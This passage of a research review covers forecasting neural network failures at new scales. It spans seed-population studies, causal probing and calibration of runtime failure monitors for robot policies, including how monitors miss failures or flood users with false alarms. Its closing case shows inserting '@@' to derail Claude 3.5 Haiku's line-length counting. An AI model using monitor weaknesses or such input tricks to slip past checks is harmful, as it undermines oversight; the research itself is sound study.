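| 1,000 | 1.83% | 0.35% | 9.51% | 0.41% |

With one pass, neither network got steadily worse as the number of nodes grew. The networks differed on longer paths, where the error of the one without the penalty rose three- to fivefold. A stress test that only added nodes would have missed most of this increase.

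Even a guaranteed network can drift over many passes. If each pass is accurate to within a factor of 1 ± δ, the error after r passes can reach

$$(1+\delta)^r - 1$$

At the 5% limit, ten passes could overestimate a distance by up to 63%. The measured errors are much smaller, but a user who needs long paths should require a much lower loss than the theorem does.

Two later papers extend these results to other algorithms. In *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks*, Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues (2026) train a set of small networks on the instructions that a single node follows, then use them at every node of a graph. They prove that, with high probability, these networks can run breadth-first search, depth-first search and Bellman-Ford without error. The proof requires limits on the number of neighbours per node and on numerical precision.

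Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, replace the parameter count with a limit on how fast the network's output can change. Suppose a new graph lies within a distance r of some training graph, on a suitable measure of similarity, and the network's error on that training graph is e. If B and B* limit how fast the outputs of the network and the true algorithm change with that distance, the error on the new graph is at most

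$$B\,r + e + B^{*} r$$

A user can calculate a value for B from the trained weights. For a plain feed-forward network, it is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch its input. The difficulty lies in r, because the training set must contain a graph close to every graph the network might receive, including much larger ones, which is possible only if a finite set of examples can cover them all. Wittig and colleagues show that suitable training sets exist for shortest paths, minimum spanning trees and some dynamic-programming problems, such as choosing items for a knapsack of limited capacity. They also prove that standard message-passing networks cannot learn a wide range of other graph tasks, whatever the training set, and describe more expressive networks that can.

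## Testing an internal signal across many trained models

The guarantees for graph networks rest on theory, so they can apply to a single network. Most internal measurements have no such theory behind them, so researchers can learn what a high or low value implies only by measuring many networks and recording which ones fail.

These networks should perform about equally well at the training scale, because otherwise their ordinary scores might already predict which will fail. They also have to differ beyond it, or there is nothing to predict. And there have to be many of them. Even if a measurement has nothing to do with failure, its rank correlation with performance across n networks varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

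$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

If an internal signal is unrelated to failure, the correlation measured between them still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.45 across six networks, 0.14 across 50 and 0.06 across 270. A correlation of 0.6 could therefore easily be luck with six networks, but is very unlikely to be luck with 50.

### Copies that agree in training and differ elsewhere

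The simplest way to get such a population is to train one network design repeatedly with different random seeds. *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization* (2026) reports on seven copies of a recurrent network trained on sequences of length 40. At length 80, their accuracy averaged 75%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. At length 320, the average was 23%, close to chance, so there was little left to predict. A population study therefore needs test sizes at which some copies still work and others don't.

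*Extrapolation by Association* (2025) found similar variation in transformers that learned to add numbers. Copies trained on the same data but starting from five sets of initial weights were stable on lengths up to 16, the longest used to train addition. Their accuracy varied considerably on lengths from 17 to 32, which appeared in training only for related tasks.

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained a much larger set of models, 278 transformers that differed only in their seeds. The training data were statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then fine-tuned each model to compute the angle between two lines that join pairs of cities. The four cities in each fine-tuning example were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. On test examples that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged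 from 7% to 50%, although the models' losses before fine-tuning were all within 5% of one another.

Fifteen models reached at least 30%. The tenth of the population with the lowest loss before fine-tuning contained two of them, about as many as a random tenth would. The tenth ranked highest by a linear probe, also applied before fine-tuning, contained seven and missed the other eight.

### Two rules that fit the same bracket strings

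Li and colleagues built a population in which models could learn different rules from the same data. The task is to accept or reject a string of brackets. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n. Two rules are

$$\text{Counting: } o(n) = c(n) \qquad\qquad \text{Nesting: } o(n) = c(n) \ \text{ and } \ o(j) \ge c(j) \text{ for every } j$$

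The string `(())` satisfies both rules and `)` satisfies neither. The string `)(` satisfies only the counting rule, because it closes a bracket before opening one. The training data contained only strings on which the two rules agree, so either rule would give perfect accuracy there. The new test data contained 1,000 strings on which they disagree. Li and colleagues scored the answers by the nesting rule, so a model that counts gets 0% on these strings and a model that checks nesting gets 100%.

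The experiment used 270 small transformers with one, two or three layers and two or four attention heads per layer, each trained with one of three strengths of weight decay. Each of the 18 combinations had 15 copies with different initial weights or data orders. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the kind used in training. On the new strings, 66 models followed the counting rule perfectly, while 28 scored at least 90% by the nesting rule. Many others fell in between, and changing only the seed could shift a model's score by more than 90 points.

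Another 18 models, all with one layer and no weight decay, judged the new strings by their first symbol. They can't have done this on familiar strings, because that shortcut gets half of the invalid ones wrong. A model can therefore have a shortcut that doesn't show up in its ordinary test score.

### Attention heads that predict the rule

The models answer at a marker after the last bracket, so Li and colleagues examined which positions each head attends to from that marker. They call a position a violation if more brackets have closed than opened by that point, like the third symbol of `())(`. A head counts as hierarchical if its attention cleanly separates violations from other positions in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both.

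No one-layer model had a hierarchical head, and none learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 deeper models, 96% of those with at least one hierarchical head got more than half of the new strings right. Of the deeper models that got more than half right, 68% had such a head. The others may have succeeded without one because a transformer can check nesting with almost uniform attention.

Li and colleagues found the pattern in the same models that these figures describe. They also tested three predictors on held-out models: the hierarchical heads, a set of 15 simple attention statistics (such as the largest weight), and the training settings alone. The table gives each predictor's AUROC for identifying models that follow the nesting rule.

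| Predictor | 120 random models held out | One combination of depth and weight decay held out |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The last column shows that attention patterns can distinguish between models whose relevant settings are identical. All 30 models in a held-out combination have the same depth and weight decay, and the only setting that differs is the number of heads, which had no significant effect on the rule. Settings could hardly have scored much above 0.5 under these conditions, so their score doesn't show that they transfer badly to new designs.

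The scores for attention may also be lower in that column because the held-out combinations that could be scored contain only deeper models. The random splits include one-layer models, which are easy to classify because they never have hierarchical heads and never learn nesting.

These results suggest starting with the training settings when choosing between solver designs. Internal measurements are more promising for choosing between copies of one design. None of the three predictors combined settings with attention, so it is unclear how much the attention patterns would add to the 0.95.

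The second population consists of 79 language models that turn statements into questions and differ essentially only in their random seeds. Moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front gives the right question for every training example. The two rules disagree on "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where the correct question starts with "Does" but the simpler first-auxiliary rule gives "Doesn't".

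Here the predictive pattern is a head in the first three layers that attends to the main auxiliary just before the model writes the question. This pattern predicted which rule a model followed with an AUROC of 0.76. The published precision and recall imply that about 76% of the models with such a head followed the main-clause rule, compared with about 40% of those without one. The pattern is informative, but it would often be wrong about an individual model.

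### Removing a predictive head

To find out whether the bracket models use their hierarchical heads, Li and colleagues made every head spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions. The effect on the new strings depended on the type of head a model had:

- Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations. Models with these heads became worse at following the nesting rule.
- Sign-matching heads attend to violations only if the string's last position is itself a violation, and otherwise attend to the other positions. Models with these heads became better at following the rule.

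Both types predicted the nesting rule about equally well, so the presence of a sign-matching head is evidence that a model follows the rule, even though the head itself hinders it. The result also held when the researchers ablated heads one at a time or replaced each head's attention with its average pattern.

This result, however, depends on classifying the heads by their behaviour on the new strings. A forecaster has only the familiar strings, and a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on those favoured violations on the new ones. When Li and colleagues classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to lower accuracy on new strings, so the heads that a forecaster could have found in advance tended to support the rule.

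Ablation on familiar data was also a poor guide to which components would matter on new data. Evening out the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 points on average, and the size of this effect correlated at just 0.24 with the effect on new strings. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate for the loss on familiar data but become unreliable elsewhere. Ablation results can carry over, since LEHD's two key dimensions mattered at every map size tested, but a component that seems unimportant at 100 cities could still matter at 1,000.

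Ablating the predictive heads in the question-formation models changed accuracy on the new sentences by less than one point. Li and colleagues therefore describe the bracket result as "a proof of existence" rather than a general rule.

### Checking a language model's mechanism on a new input

Huang and colleagues come to a more favourable view of causal features. They start from a task whose solution they already understand. To decide whether a price lies within a range, for example, a model has to check that it is above the lower limit and below the upper one. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, has three steps:

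1. Find the part of the activations that stores an intermediate result, by swapping it between familiar inputs and checking that the answer changes as expected.
2. Run the model on the new input and copy out the same part.
3. Paste it into the model's runs on k familiar inputs that it answers correctly, and record how often the output is the one that the pasted result should produce.

If V is the stored result and B is everything else in the activations, the method estimates how strongly V determines the answer Y when B varies:

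$$P(Y \mid V) = \mathbb{E}_B\big[P(Y \mid V, B)\big]$$

A low value suggests that the model did not compute the intermediate result in its usual way, so its answer is less trustworthy. The method needs no examples of wrong answers, but it has to run the model k times for each prediction.

Value probing is an alternative that takes less compute. It trains a linear classifier to predict the intermediate result from the same part of the activations, and treats the classifier's confidence as the chance that the model's answer is right.

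Huang and colleagues tested these methods mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with five tasks and ten ways of changing the inputs. The table shows AUROCs for six of the changes. The confidence column gives the best result from four ways of using the model's output probabilities, and the next column gives the result for an ordinary probe trained to predict correctness from activations at the last prompt token.

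| Task and change | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a price range; new currency symbol | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Find the name that isn't repeated; Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Name a city's country; template in another language | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Answer exam questions; distracting extra option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
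| Hide knowledge of Harry Potter; reworded request | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Hide knowledge of Harry Potter; longer passages | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes and improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Value probing was usually weaker. The ordinary probe scored 0.96 on familiar price questions, higher than counterfactual simulation, but fell to 0.63 with the new currency symbol, so its high score on familiar data did not predict how well it would work after the change.

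Counterfactual simulation's advantage over one confidence measure also grew as the task got harder for the model. In the city task, Huang and colleagues put two example cities from a single country before each question. The model was 89% accurate with examples from Vietnam and 72% accurate with examples from Suriname. The confidence measure's AUROC fell from 0.90 with the Vietnam examples to 0.69 with the Suriname examples, while counterfactual simulation's stayed at 0.93.

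The last row of the table is the closest to a test of size, since it uses passages of 128 words instead of 10 to 64. On these passages, the model's own confidence predicted errors better than counterfactual simulation did. This is only one moderate change in one model, but it doesn't support the idea that counterfactual simulation's advantage extends to longer inputs.

### Does a predictive feature have to be a cause?

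The two results are compatible because the groups predict different things. Li and colleagues predict which of many models follows a rule, while Huang and colleagues predict which of a single model's answers are right. A by-product of training can show which models follow the rule if the training that produces the rule also tends to produce the by-product. It is less useful for predicting which answers are right, because it can change with the input even when the computation behind the answer doesn't.

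Together, the studies show that a feature can predict a behaviour without supporting it, and that the reverse is also possible. Huang and colleagues found activations in early layers that strongly affected the answer but did little to predict whether it was correct. They suspect the model computes these values easily whether or not it goes on to make a mistake.

Yang and Park provide stronger evidence that representations can cause differences between models. They took two models that generalised poorly and trained them to match the fifth-layer activations of a model that generalised well. After fine-tuning with the matching still applied, the two models' accuracy on the mixed examples was 28% and 27%. When they trained the same two models to match the good model's output probabilities instead, accuracy was 7%. They also used 274 models as teachers for one recipient, and the recipient's accuracy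 rose with the teacher's (r = 0.70).

So the fifth-layer representation helps determine how well these models generalise, but the probe found fewer than half of the best ones. Even when researchers know which representation affects generalisation, they still have to find the right property of it to measure to forecast generalisation well.

A dependable correlation is enough for choosing between solvers, but repairing a solver requires knowing the cause, because strengthening a sign-matching head, for instance, could worsen the behaviour it predicts.

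### How tightly a network packs its classes

Chou and colleagues looked for warning signs without trying to identify a mechanism. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. For each pairing of architecture and optimiser, they trained 48 networks, covering every combination of four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and three seeds. All the networks had test accuracies between 88% and 95%.

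To score a network on new classes, they froze it and trained a linear classifier on its last activations before the output. This score measures how useful the network's features are for telling the new classes apart. Unlike an optimality gap, it doesn't measure errors in the network's own answers.

Their markers describe the cloud of points formed by the activations for one class. A simple one is the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the cloud spreads in. If λ_i is the variance of the cloud along its i-th principal direction, the ratio is

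$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Four directions with equal variance give D = 4. If one has variance 9 and the other three have variance 1, D falls to 144/84, or about 1.7. Their main marker, effective dimension, is a similar quantity that gives more weight to the points that matter most for separating the classes. They combine it with effective utility, which lies between 0 and 1 and falls when a network compresses its classes without making them easier to separate.

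The table shows the range of correlations with accuracy on new classes, over 16 combinations of architecture, optimiser and new dataset.

| Measured on the original classes | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Effective utility | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Average distance within a class | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Participation ratio | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Test accuracy | −0.96 | 0.76 |

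Test accuracy sometimes correlated strongly with performance on new classes, but the direction of the correlation varied. For the VGG-19 architecture, the correlation was −0.96 with one optimiser and 0.41 with another. Using test accuracy to predict performance on new classes would therefore require knowing which case applied, whereas the correlation for effective dimension was always in the same direction.

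The published descriptions of that direction conflict. In the abstract, Chou and colleagues write that reductions in effective dimension and utility predict weaker performance, but in one sentence on their conference poster they give larger values as the sign of failure. The abstract is correct, because all 16 correlations for both markers are positive, including on the poster, and the poster's discussion gives excessive compression as the warning sign. *Finding Fingerprints of Out-Of-Distribution Failures from In-Distribution Geometry*, an earlier version of the study, also links compression to poor generalisation.

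The confusion is understandable, because compression helps on the original task. Let N be the smallest number of dimensions in which P classes usually remain separable after a random projection. In the theory behind the markers, with effective dimension D, utility Ψ and relative spread R,

$$N = \frac{P\,D}{\Psi\,(1 + R^{-2})}$$

If Ψ and R stay the same, halving D halves N, so the original classes become easier to separate. Chou and colleagues suggest that a network which compresses too far has specialised in those classes and kept few features that would suit others. Untrained networks have very high dimension but generalise poorly, so higher dimension is a good sign only among trained networks of similar accuracy.

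The evidence has two gaps. The markers that Chou and colleagues compared don't include learning rate and weight decay, which varied in every group of networks and might predict the results by themselves, as training settings did for the bracket models. And the test on publicly available networks, which was weak because always choosing the older weights did almost as well, doesn't show that effective dimension and utility predict better than other markers. That pair was right in 73% of the comparisons, and other markers and pairs were right in 62% to 76%.

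### A population of routing solvers

None of the populations used to test an internal signal varied the size of the input. The familiar and new bracket strings had the same range of lengths, the image classifiers received images of a fixed size, and the longer Harry Potter passages went to a single model. A study of routing solvers could fill this gap as follows:

1. **Train.** Train 120 solvers on 50-city maps, using the POMO and LEHD designs with three depths, two strengths of weight decay and ten seeds for each combination.
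2. **Match.** Within each design, keep only solvers whose gaps at 50 cities lie in a narrow band fixed beforehand.
3. **Measure.** Using only 50-city maps, record the logit spread of each head, the accuracy of look-ahead probes, the response to patching the starting city, and the participation ratio of the city embeddings.
4. **Forecast.** Use half of the 12 combinations to choose one measurement and a rule that turns it into a ranking and a breakdown size. Write down the forecasts for the other half before running them on larger maps.
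5. **Test.** Run every solver on the same uniform maps of 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 cities with greedy decoding.

The main score would be the rank correlation among copies that differ only in their seeds, averaged over the six test combinations. With ten copies in each combination, this average would have a standard deviation of about 0.14 by chance, so a value of 0.3 or more would probably reflect a real relationship. Dropping poorly matched solvers in step 2 would make the test less sensitive, so the band shouldn't be too narrow. A further round could choose the measurement using only POMO and then test it on LEHD, to see whether it also works on a different design.

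An internal measurement would also have to improve on predictors that are easier to obtain, namely the gap at 50 cities, the training settings, and the gap at 100 cities. The 100-city gap is the hardest of these to beat, because it takes little time to measure and already includes some of the effect of size.

Training would take the most time. At LEHD's measured speed, running all 120 solvers on 128 maps of 1,000 cities would take a little over three hours. Computing the reference tours with Concorde would take about eight hours, but this would only have to be done once because every solver gets the same maps.

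One extra set of maps could separate the effect of the number of cities from the effect of their spacing. Fifty cities in a square with sides of 0.22 are as dense as 1,000 cities in the full unit square. A solver that fails on these maps has a problem with short distances even when there are few cities.

The same population could help show whether a successful predictor is also a cause of failure. If solvers with a small logit spread break down earliest, researchers could multiply the attention scores in every solver by a suitable factor and run the large maps again. If the solvers with the smallest spread improve most, flat attention probably contributed to their failure. If none improve, the spread could still help in choosing a solver, but not in repairing one. Graph networks need a similar test on newly trained copies, which could check, for example, the 90% threshold observed in the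 connectivity networks.

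## Warning signals while the policy is running

A monitor can also read a policy's activations while the policy is running under new conditions, and raise an alarm about the current run. It has to warn before the run fails, without stopping runs that would have succeeded. It doesn't have to predict the size at which the policy breaks down.

Much recent work on monitors concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs), networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot arm's movements. The robot studies below change the camera image, the objects or the task. They show how monitors succeed and fail, but because none of them tests larger problems, they don't show whether a monitor would work at a new scale.

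### One activation per step in OpenVLA

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, monitored OpenVLA, a VLA with 7 billion parameters, on five simulated tasks from the LIBERO-10 benchmark. With an unaltered camera image, the robot completed 57 of 100 runs. With a black rectangle covering part of the image, it completed 17. The study had four steps:

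1. **Record.** Save one activation vector per step from a single layer (8, 10 or 16 of 32).
2. **Label.** In each failed run, take the failure time as the first moment when the robot grasps the wrong object, drops something or stops making progress. If none of these happens, use the time limit.
3. **Fit.** Train two linear monitors on the covered-camera runs.
4. **Score.** Test how well each monitor ranks the last 15 steps before failure above earlier steps in failed runs.

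The simpler monitor uses the direction from the average activation in successful runs to the average in failed runs. For an activation h, its score is

$$r = h \cdot \frac{\mu_{\text{fail}} - \mu_{\text{succ}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{fail}} - \mu_{\text{succ}} \rVert}$$

The other is a logistic probe trained on the step labels. For a baseline that needs no activations, Mahato and Ren shifted the image slightly several times and measured how much the resulting actions differed.

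| AUROC, covered camera | Layer 8 | Layer 10 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.666 | 0.585 | 0.654 |
| Logistic probe | 0.952 | 0.801 | 0.972 |

Action disagreement scored 0.496, no better than guessing. The probe scored 0.972, but its fitting and evaluation runs shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so this score does not measure how well it works on new runs.

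The probe may also have picked up on how far the run had progressed. When a run fails by reaching the time limit, the steps before failure are its last steps. This cue can be strong. In *WorldGuide* (2026), a failure probe that reads a separate network modeling the robot's surroundings scored 0.993, but a control based only on progress in successful runs scored 0.972. The study therefore trained a second probe on late stretches of both failed and successful runs, so that elapsed time could not separate them.

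When Mahato and Ren applied the layer-16 probe, without refitting it, to runs with a jittering camera, its AUROC fell to 0.689. The mean-difference monitor fell only from 0.654 to 0.635. They also tried altered colours, but the robot completed all 100 runs, so there were no failures to detect. That is hard to reconcile with its 43 failures on unaltered images, and they don't explain the discrepancy.

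### High scores and frequent alarms

Mahato and Ren set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of step scores on runs with the unaltered image. A warning began after two consecutive scores above the threshold and lasted three steps. The layer-16 probe averaged 3.32 warnings per run across successful and failed runs.

The choice of threshold explains much of this. By definition, 5% of steps score above the 95th percentile, however good the probe is. The published warning rates imply that runs averaged about 380 steps, so about 19 steps per run were above the threshold. If 43 of 100 runs failed, each with a 16-step pre-failure window, those windows made up only 1.8% of all steps. Even a perfect probe would therefore have wrongly flagged more than 3% of all steps.

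A threshold set for single steps also doesn't account for the added chance of a false alarm with every step of a run. If each of 380 steps had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, only 2% of successful runs would finish without one. To limit false alarms to 5% of successful runs, the rate would have to be about one in 7,400 steps. In practice, neighbouring scores are correlated, so alarms cluster and the rate could be higher, but it would still have to be far below 1%.

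AUROC measures none of this because it doesn't use a threshold. In this study, it also excluded successful runs. Averaged over all detection rates, only 35% of the steps the probe flagged were in the pre-failure window, because pre-failure steps are rare (the base-rate effect described earlier).

Frequent alarms can make a monitor seem to predict failure earlier than it does. On covered-camera runs in which the robot did nothing during each warning, the probe's average lead time was 182 steps. Mahato and Ren trained it to recognise only the last 20 steps before failure, so most of that lead probably came from warnings that had little to do with the failure. *LM-X* (2026) makes lead times comparable by fixing the false-alarm rate at 10% of successful runs. At that rate, its uncertainty signal warned 0.93 seconds before failure on average, or 1.54 seconds when the policy had been pretrained.

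### Setting the threshold on successful runs

A sounder method calibrates the threshold on whole runs:

1. Collect n successful runs that played no part in training the monitor.
2. Record the highest score in each run.
3. Sort these maxima and set the threshold at the k-th smallest, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold is at most α. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs and α = 5%, which gives k = 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 maxima. With fewer than 19 runs, k would exceed n, and no finite threshold could guarantee a chance of at most 5%.

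The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. With 19 runs, the threshold's true false-alarm rate still has a 13.5% chance of being above 10%.

Some monitors use a threshold that changes during the run. *SAFE* (2025), which trains a small network on a VLA's activations, sets the threshold at each time step by adding a margin to the average score of successful runs at that step. In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) prefer a constant threshold because new conditions can change how fast a robot works, so the same time step may no longer correspond to the same stage of the task.

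Neither kind of threshold is guaranteed to hold under new conditions. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 repetitions of a calibration experiment with different seeds or held-out tasks. Thresholds based on the maxima of successful runs met their false-alarm target in 57–71% of repetitions on familiar tasks, but in at most 21% on unfamiliar ones. Some misses on familiar tasks are expected because the guarantee applies only to the average across repetitions, but the lower rate on unfamiliar tasks shows that the thresholds did not transfer to them.

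Their own method looks for a threshold that, with 90% confidence, keeps the false-alarm rate within a set limit and catches a minimum share of failures before they happen. In 4 to 7 of the 14 repetitions, depending on the target, it found no such threshold and gave none. In the others, the false-alarm limit always held on familiar tasks and held 40–86% of the time on unfamiliar ones. Part of that advantage may come from leaving out the hardest repetitions, but a user benefits from knowing in advance that a monitor can't meet the requirements.

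Calibrating on deliberately altered runs also helps. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions to both training and calibration. For one policy on a real robot, the F1 score rose from 0.41 to 0.54. That is still poor, because a detector that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73.

### Internal signals against action-based signals

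Other studies don't reproduce the large advantage that activations had over actions in OpenVLA. The table gives AUROCs for ranking single steps within failed runs in the OpenVLA row, and for ranking whole runs in the other rows.

| Test | Best internal score | Best action-based score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, covered camera (Mahato and Ren) | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Unfamiliar tasks, average of four simulated tests (*SAFE*) | 0.78 | 0.71 |
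| Twelve simulated shifts (Lee and Har) | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Cup of a new colour, real robot (Lee and Har) | 0.95 | 0.86 |

(For *SAFE*, the action-based column includes only methods that could run on all four tests.)

The best method in Lee and Har's simulations makes four copies of the policy with slightly altered weights and measures how much their actions differ from one another and from the original's. Lee and Har's internal scores measure only how far an activation lies from those of successful runs. This distance is an unreliable sign of failure because a robot can succeed in a scene that looks unfamiliar. *SAFE* also learns from failed runs, which probably explains part of its better result. It tested the two distance methods that Lee and Har used, and both again did worse than action-based scores, even with access to failed runs.

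These whole-run scores give credit for alarms that come after the failure. *FailPatch* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. Its probe separates the steps before a failure from those at and after it, so it detects a failure that has already begun.

Podolinsky and colleagues count an alarm only if it comes no later than the failure. They train their probe only on the part of each failed run before the failure. Their score is the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Random alarms would score at most 20%. *ActProbe* (2026) and STAC both use the policy's actions as their signal. ActProbe measures the size of the planned movements and their consistency over time, and STAC compares successive plans.

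| Unfamiliar conditions | Podolinsky and colleagues | SAFE (LSTM version) | STAC | ActProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, policy π0.5 | 47.9% | 34.9% | 36.4% | 26.7% |
| LIBERO-10, policy GR00T | 47.4% | 51.2% | 17.5% | 30.1% |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 40.2% | 40.4% | 28.0% | 22.7% |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 39.0% | 30.1% | 21.5% | 13.6% |

Here the internal probes usually warn earlier, and the two action-based methods are sometimes close to random. *ActProbe* concludes the opposite, that its two action signals are enough to detect failures. Even the best probe is much less useful on unfamiliar tasks. Podolinsky and colleagues' probe scored 68–75% on familiar tasks in the same four settings.

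The two kinds of signal also catch different failures. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) found that inconsistent plans reveal jerky, erratic movement, while unusual activations tend to reveal a robot that repeats the same attempt or falls back on a default movement. Both signals can miss a robot that confidently ignores its instruction. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either signal crosses its threshold, whereas *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) requires both to cross. If each threshold allows false alarms in 5% of successful runs, accepting either signal allows them in up to 10% and requiring both allows them in at most 5%, but requiring both misses any failure that only one signal detects.

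A detector can also score well just by recognising the task. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, found that the usual LIBERO-10 test mainly rewards distinguishing well-practised tasks from poorly covered ones. The test gives little information about how well a detector predicts which attempts at a given task will fail. Similarly, a detector that only counts cities can score well on a mix of map sizes.

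### Predicting whether a reasoning model will finish

The language-model study closest to a test of length examines reasoning that does not finish within a token limit. In *Token Budget Saturation*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 200 competition mathematics problems and stopped each attempt at 10,000 tokens. The model finished 62% of the problems and got 90% of those right, but it got only 7% of the unfinished ones right. A monitor that detected hopeless attempts early could save most of the computation they use.

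At token 50, a linear probe on the activations predicted with an AUROC of 0.615 whether the model would finish. A baseline using output statistics, such as repetition and per-token uncertainty, reached 0.541. The probe did better at eight of nine positions between tokens 50 and 300, by 0.035 on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.063). (The figure of 0.608 comes from token 150, at the best of 28 layers.)

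The signal may be even weaker. Oladri and colleagues replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with one minus that value. If they did this separately for each test group of about 40 problems, a probe with no information would average about 0.58 instead of 0.5.

Problem difficulty is also a stronger predictor than the probe. In an earlier run on the same problems, a problem's number in the exam, which roughly tracks difficulty, had a correlation of 0.43 with whether the model finished. This is equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.75, well above the probe's.

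*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports a much higher AUROC for predicting the outcome, 0.84 after only four reasoning tokens. The model has hardly started reasoning by then, so much of this signal must come from the question. The study finds that the activations encode how easy the question is.

### What a monitor for a routing solver would read

A routing monitor would need its own definition of failure, because a bad tour has no single moment like a dropped cup. One option is to measure how much each choice costs. Let C_t be the length of the best complete tour that begins with the first t cities chosen. Another choice can never shorten this tour, so the cost of step t is

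$$r_t = C_t - C_{t-1} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t = L - L^*$$

The values of r_t add up exactly to the tour's excess length. A researcher could calculate them on 100-city maps with an exact solver, train a probe to predict r_t from the activations, and add up the probe's predictions on a larger map.

Where a monitor should read activations depends on the solver. AM and POMO compute their city embeddings before the first move, so a monitor could score a map before the tour begins, though it would miss decoder failures. For LEHD, the monitor would have to read the decoder at every step. Most steps on a 1,000-city map exceed LEHD's training range, so activations may be out of range even on maps LEHD solves well, and a monitor that measures only unfamiliarity could flag every large map.

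The monitor would have to predict failures better than signals that need no activations, such as the number of crossings in the tour or a difference in tour length between rotated copies of the map. Rotation doesn't change the optimal length, so if the solver's tours for two copies differ in length, at least one is not optimal.

Early warning matters less here than in robotics, because LEHD takes less than a second per 1,000-city map and nobody has to start driving the route before it is finished. The monitor would mainly be useful for choosing which maps to send to a slower, better solver.

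The alarm's threshold would not transfer automatically to longer tours, because they give more chances for a false alarm. If a threshold flags 5% of good 100-city tours, and the chance of an alarm at each step is independent and stays the same, it would flag 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, of good 1,000-city tours. Using the average score per step instead of the maximum would remove this effect, but would not correct for any change in the scores on larger maps. For that, the user would need to recalibrate the threshold on some larger maps with known good tours.

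## Using internal findings to choose stress tests

Recalibrating a monitor means running the solver at the new size, and nobody can run every possible map. Internal findings can help decide which inputs to try first. Lee and colleagues suggest this approach, using a translation model as an example. If the model's features for profession and gender overlap, testers could write sentences about female doctors before anyone has noticed a bias, then check whether the overlap harms the translations. An internal finding is useful here if it leads to failures sooner than a random choice of inputs would, even if it can't forecast the size at which the solver breaks down.

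### Misleading a language model's character count

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text wrapped at a fixed width. The model receives tokens (words or parts of words) without their lengths, so it has to work out whether the next word still fits on the line. It does so in roughly four steps:

1. Attention heads in the first two layers add up the token lengths since the last newline to estimate the number of characters in the current line.
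2. A partly different set of heads does the same for earlier lines, and the newline tokens store the width.
3. "Boundary heads" compare the two numbers. Each attends strongly to the previous newline when the line is a certain distance from its limit.
4. Later layers compare the space left with the length of the word the model is about to write.

The researchers tested this account by changing the model's activations. Six directions capture 95% of the variation between the average activations for different counts. Removing them had a large effect only where the next token was a newline, and replacing one count with another changed whether the model broke the line.

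The search for a weakness began with how the counting heads behave in other kinds of text. In records of code changes, these heads sometimes attend to the marker `@@` instead of the previous newline, perhaps because a line count might sensibly start there. This suggested that the same marker in ordinary prose would disrupt the count.

They tested this on a prompt in which the next word, "aluminum", would take the line just past its limit of 50 characters. The model originally gave a newline a probability of 0.79. When they inserted `@@` without changing the line length, the heads also attended to it, and the model no longer reliably predicted the newline. Inserting `@@` also caused errors when they asked the model directly to compare the lengths of two pieces of text.

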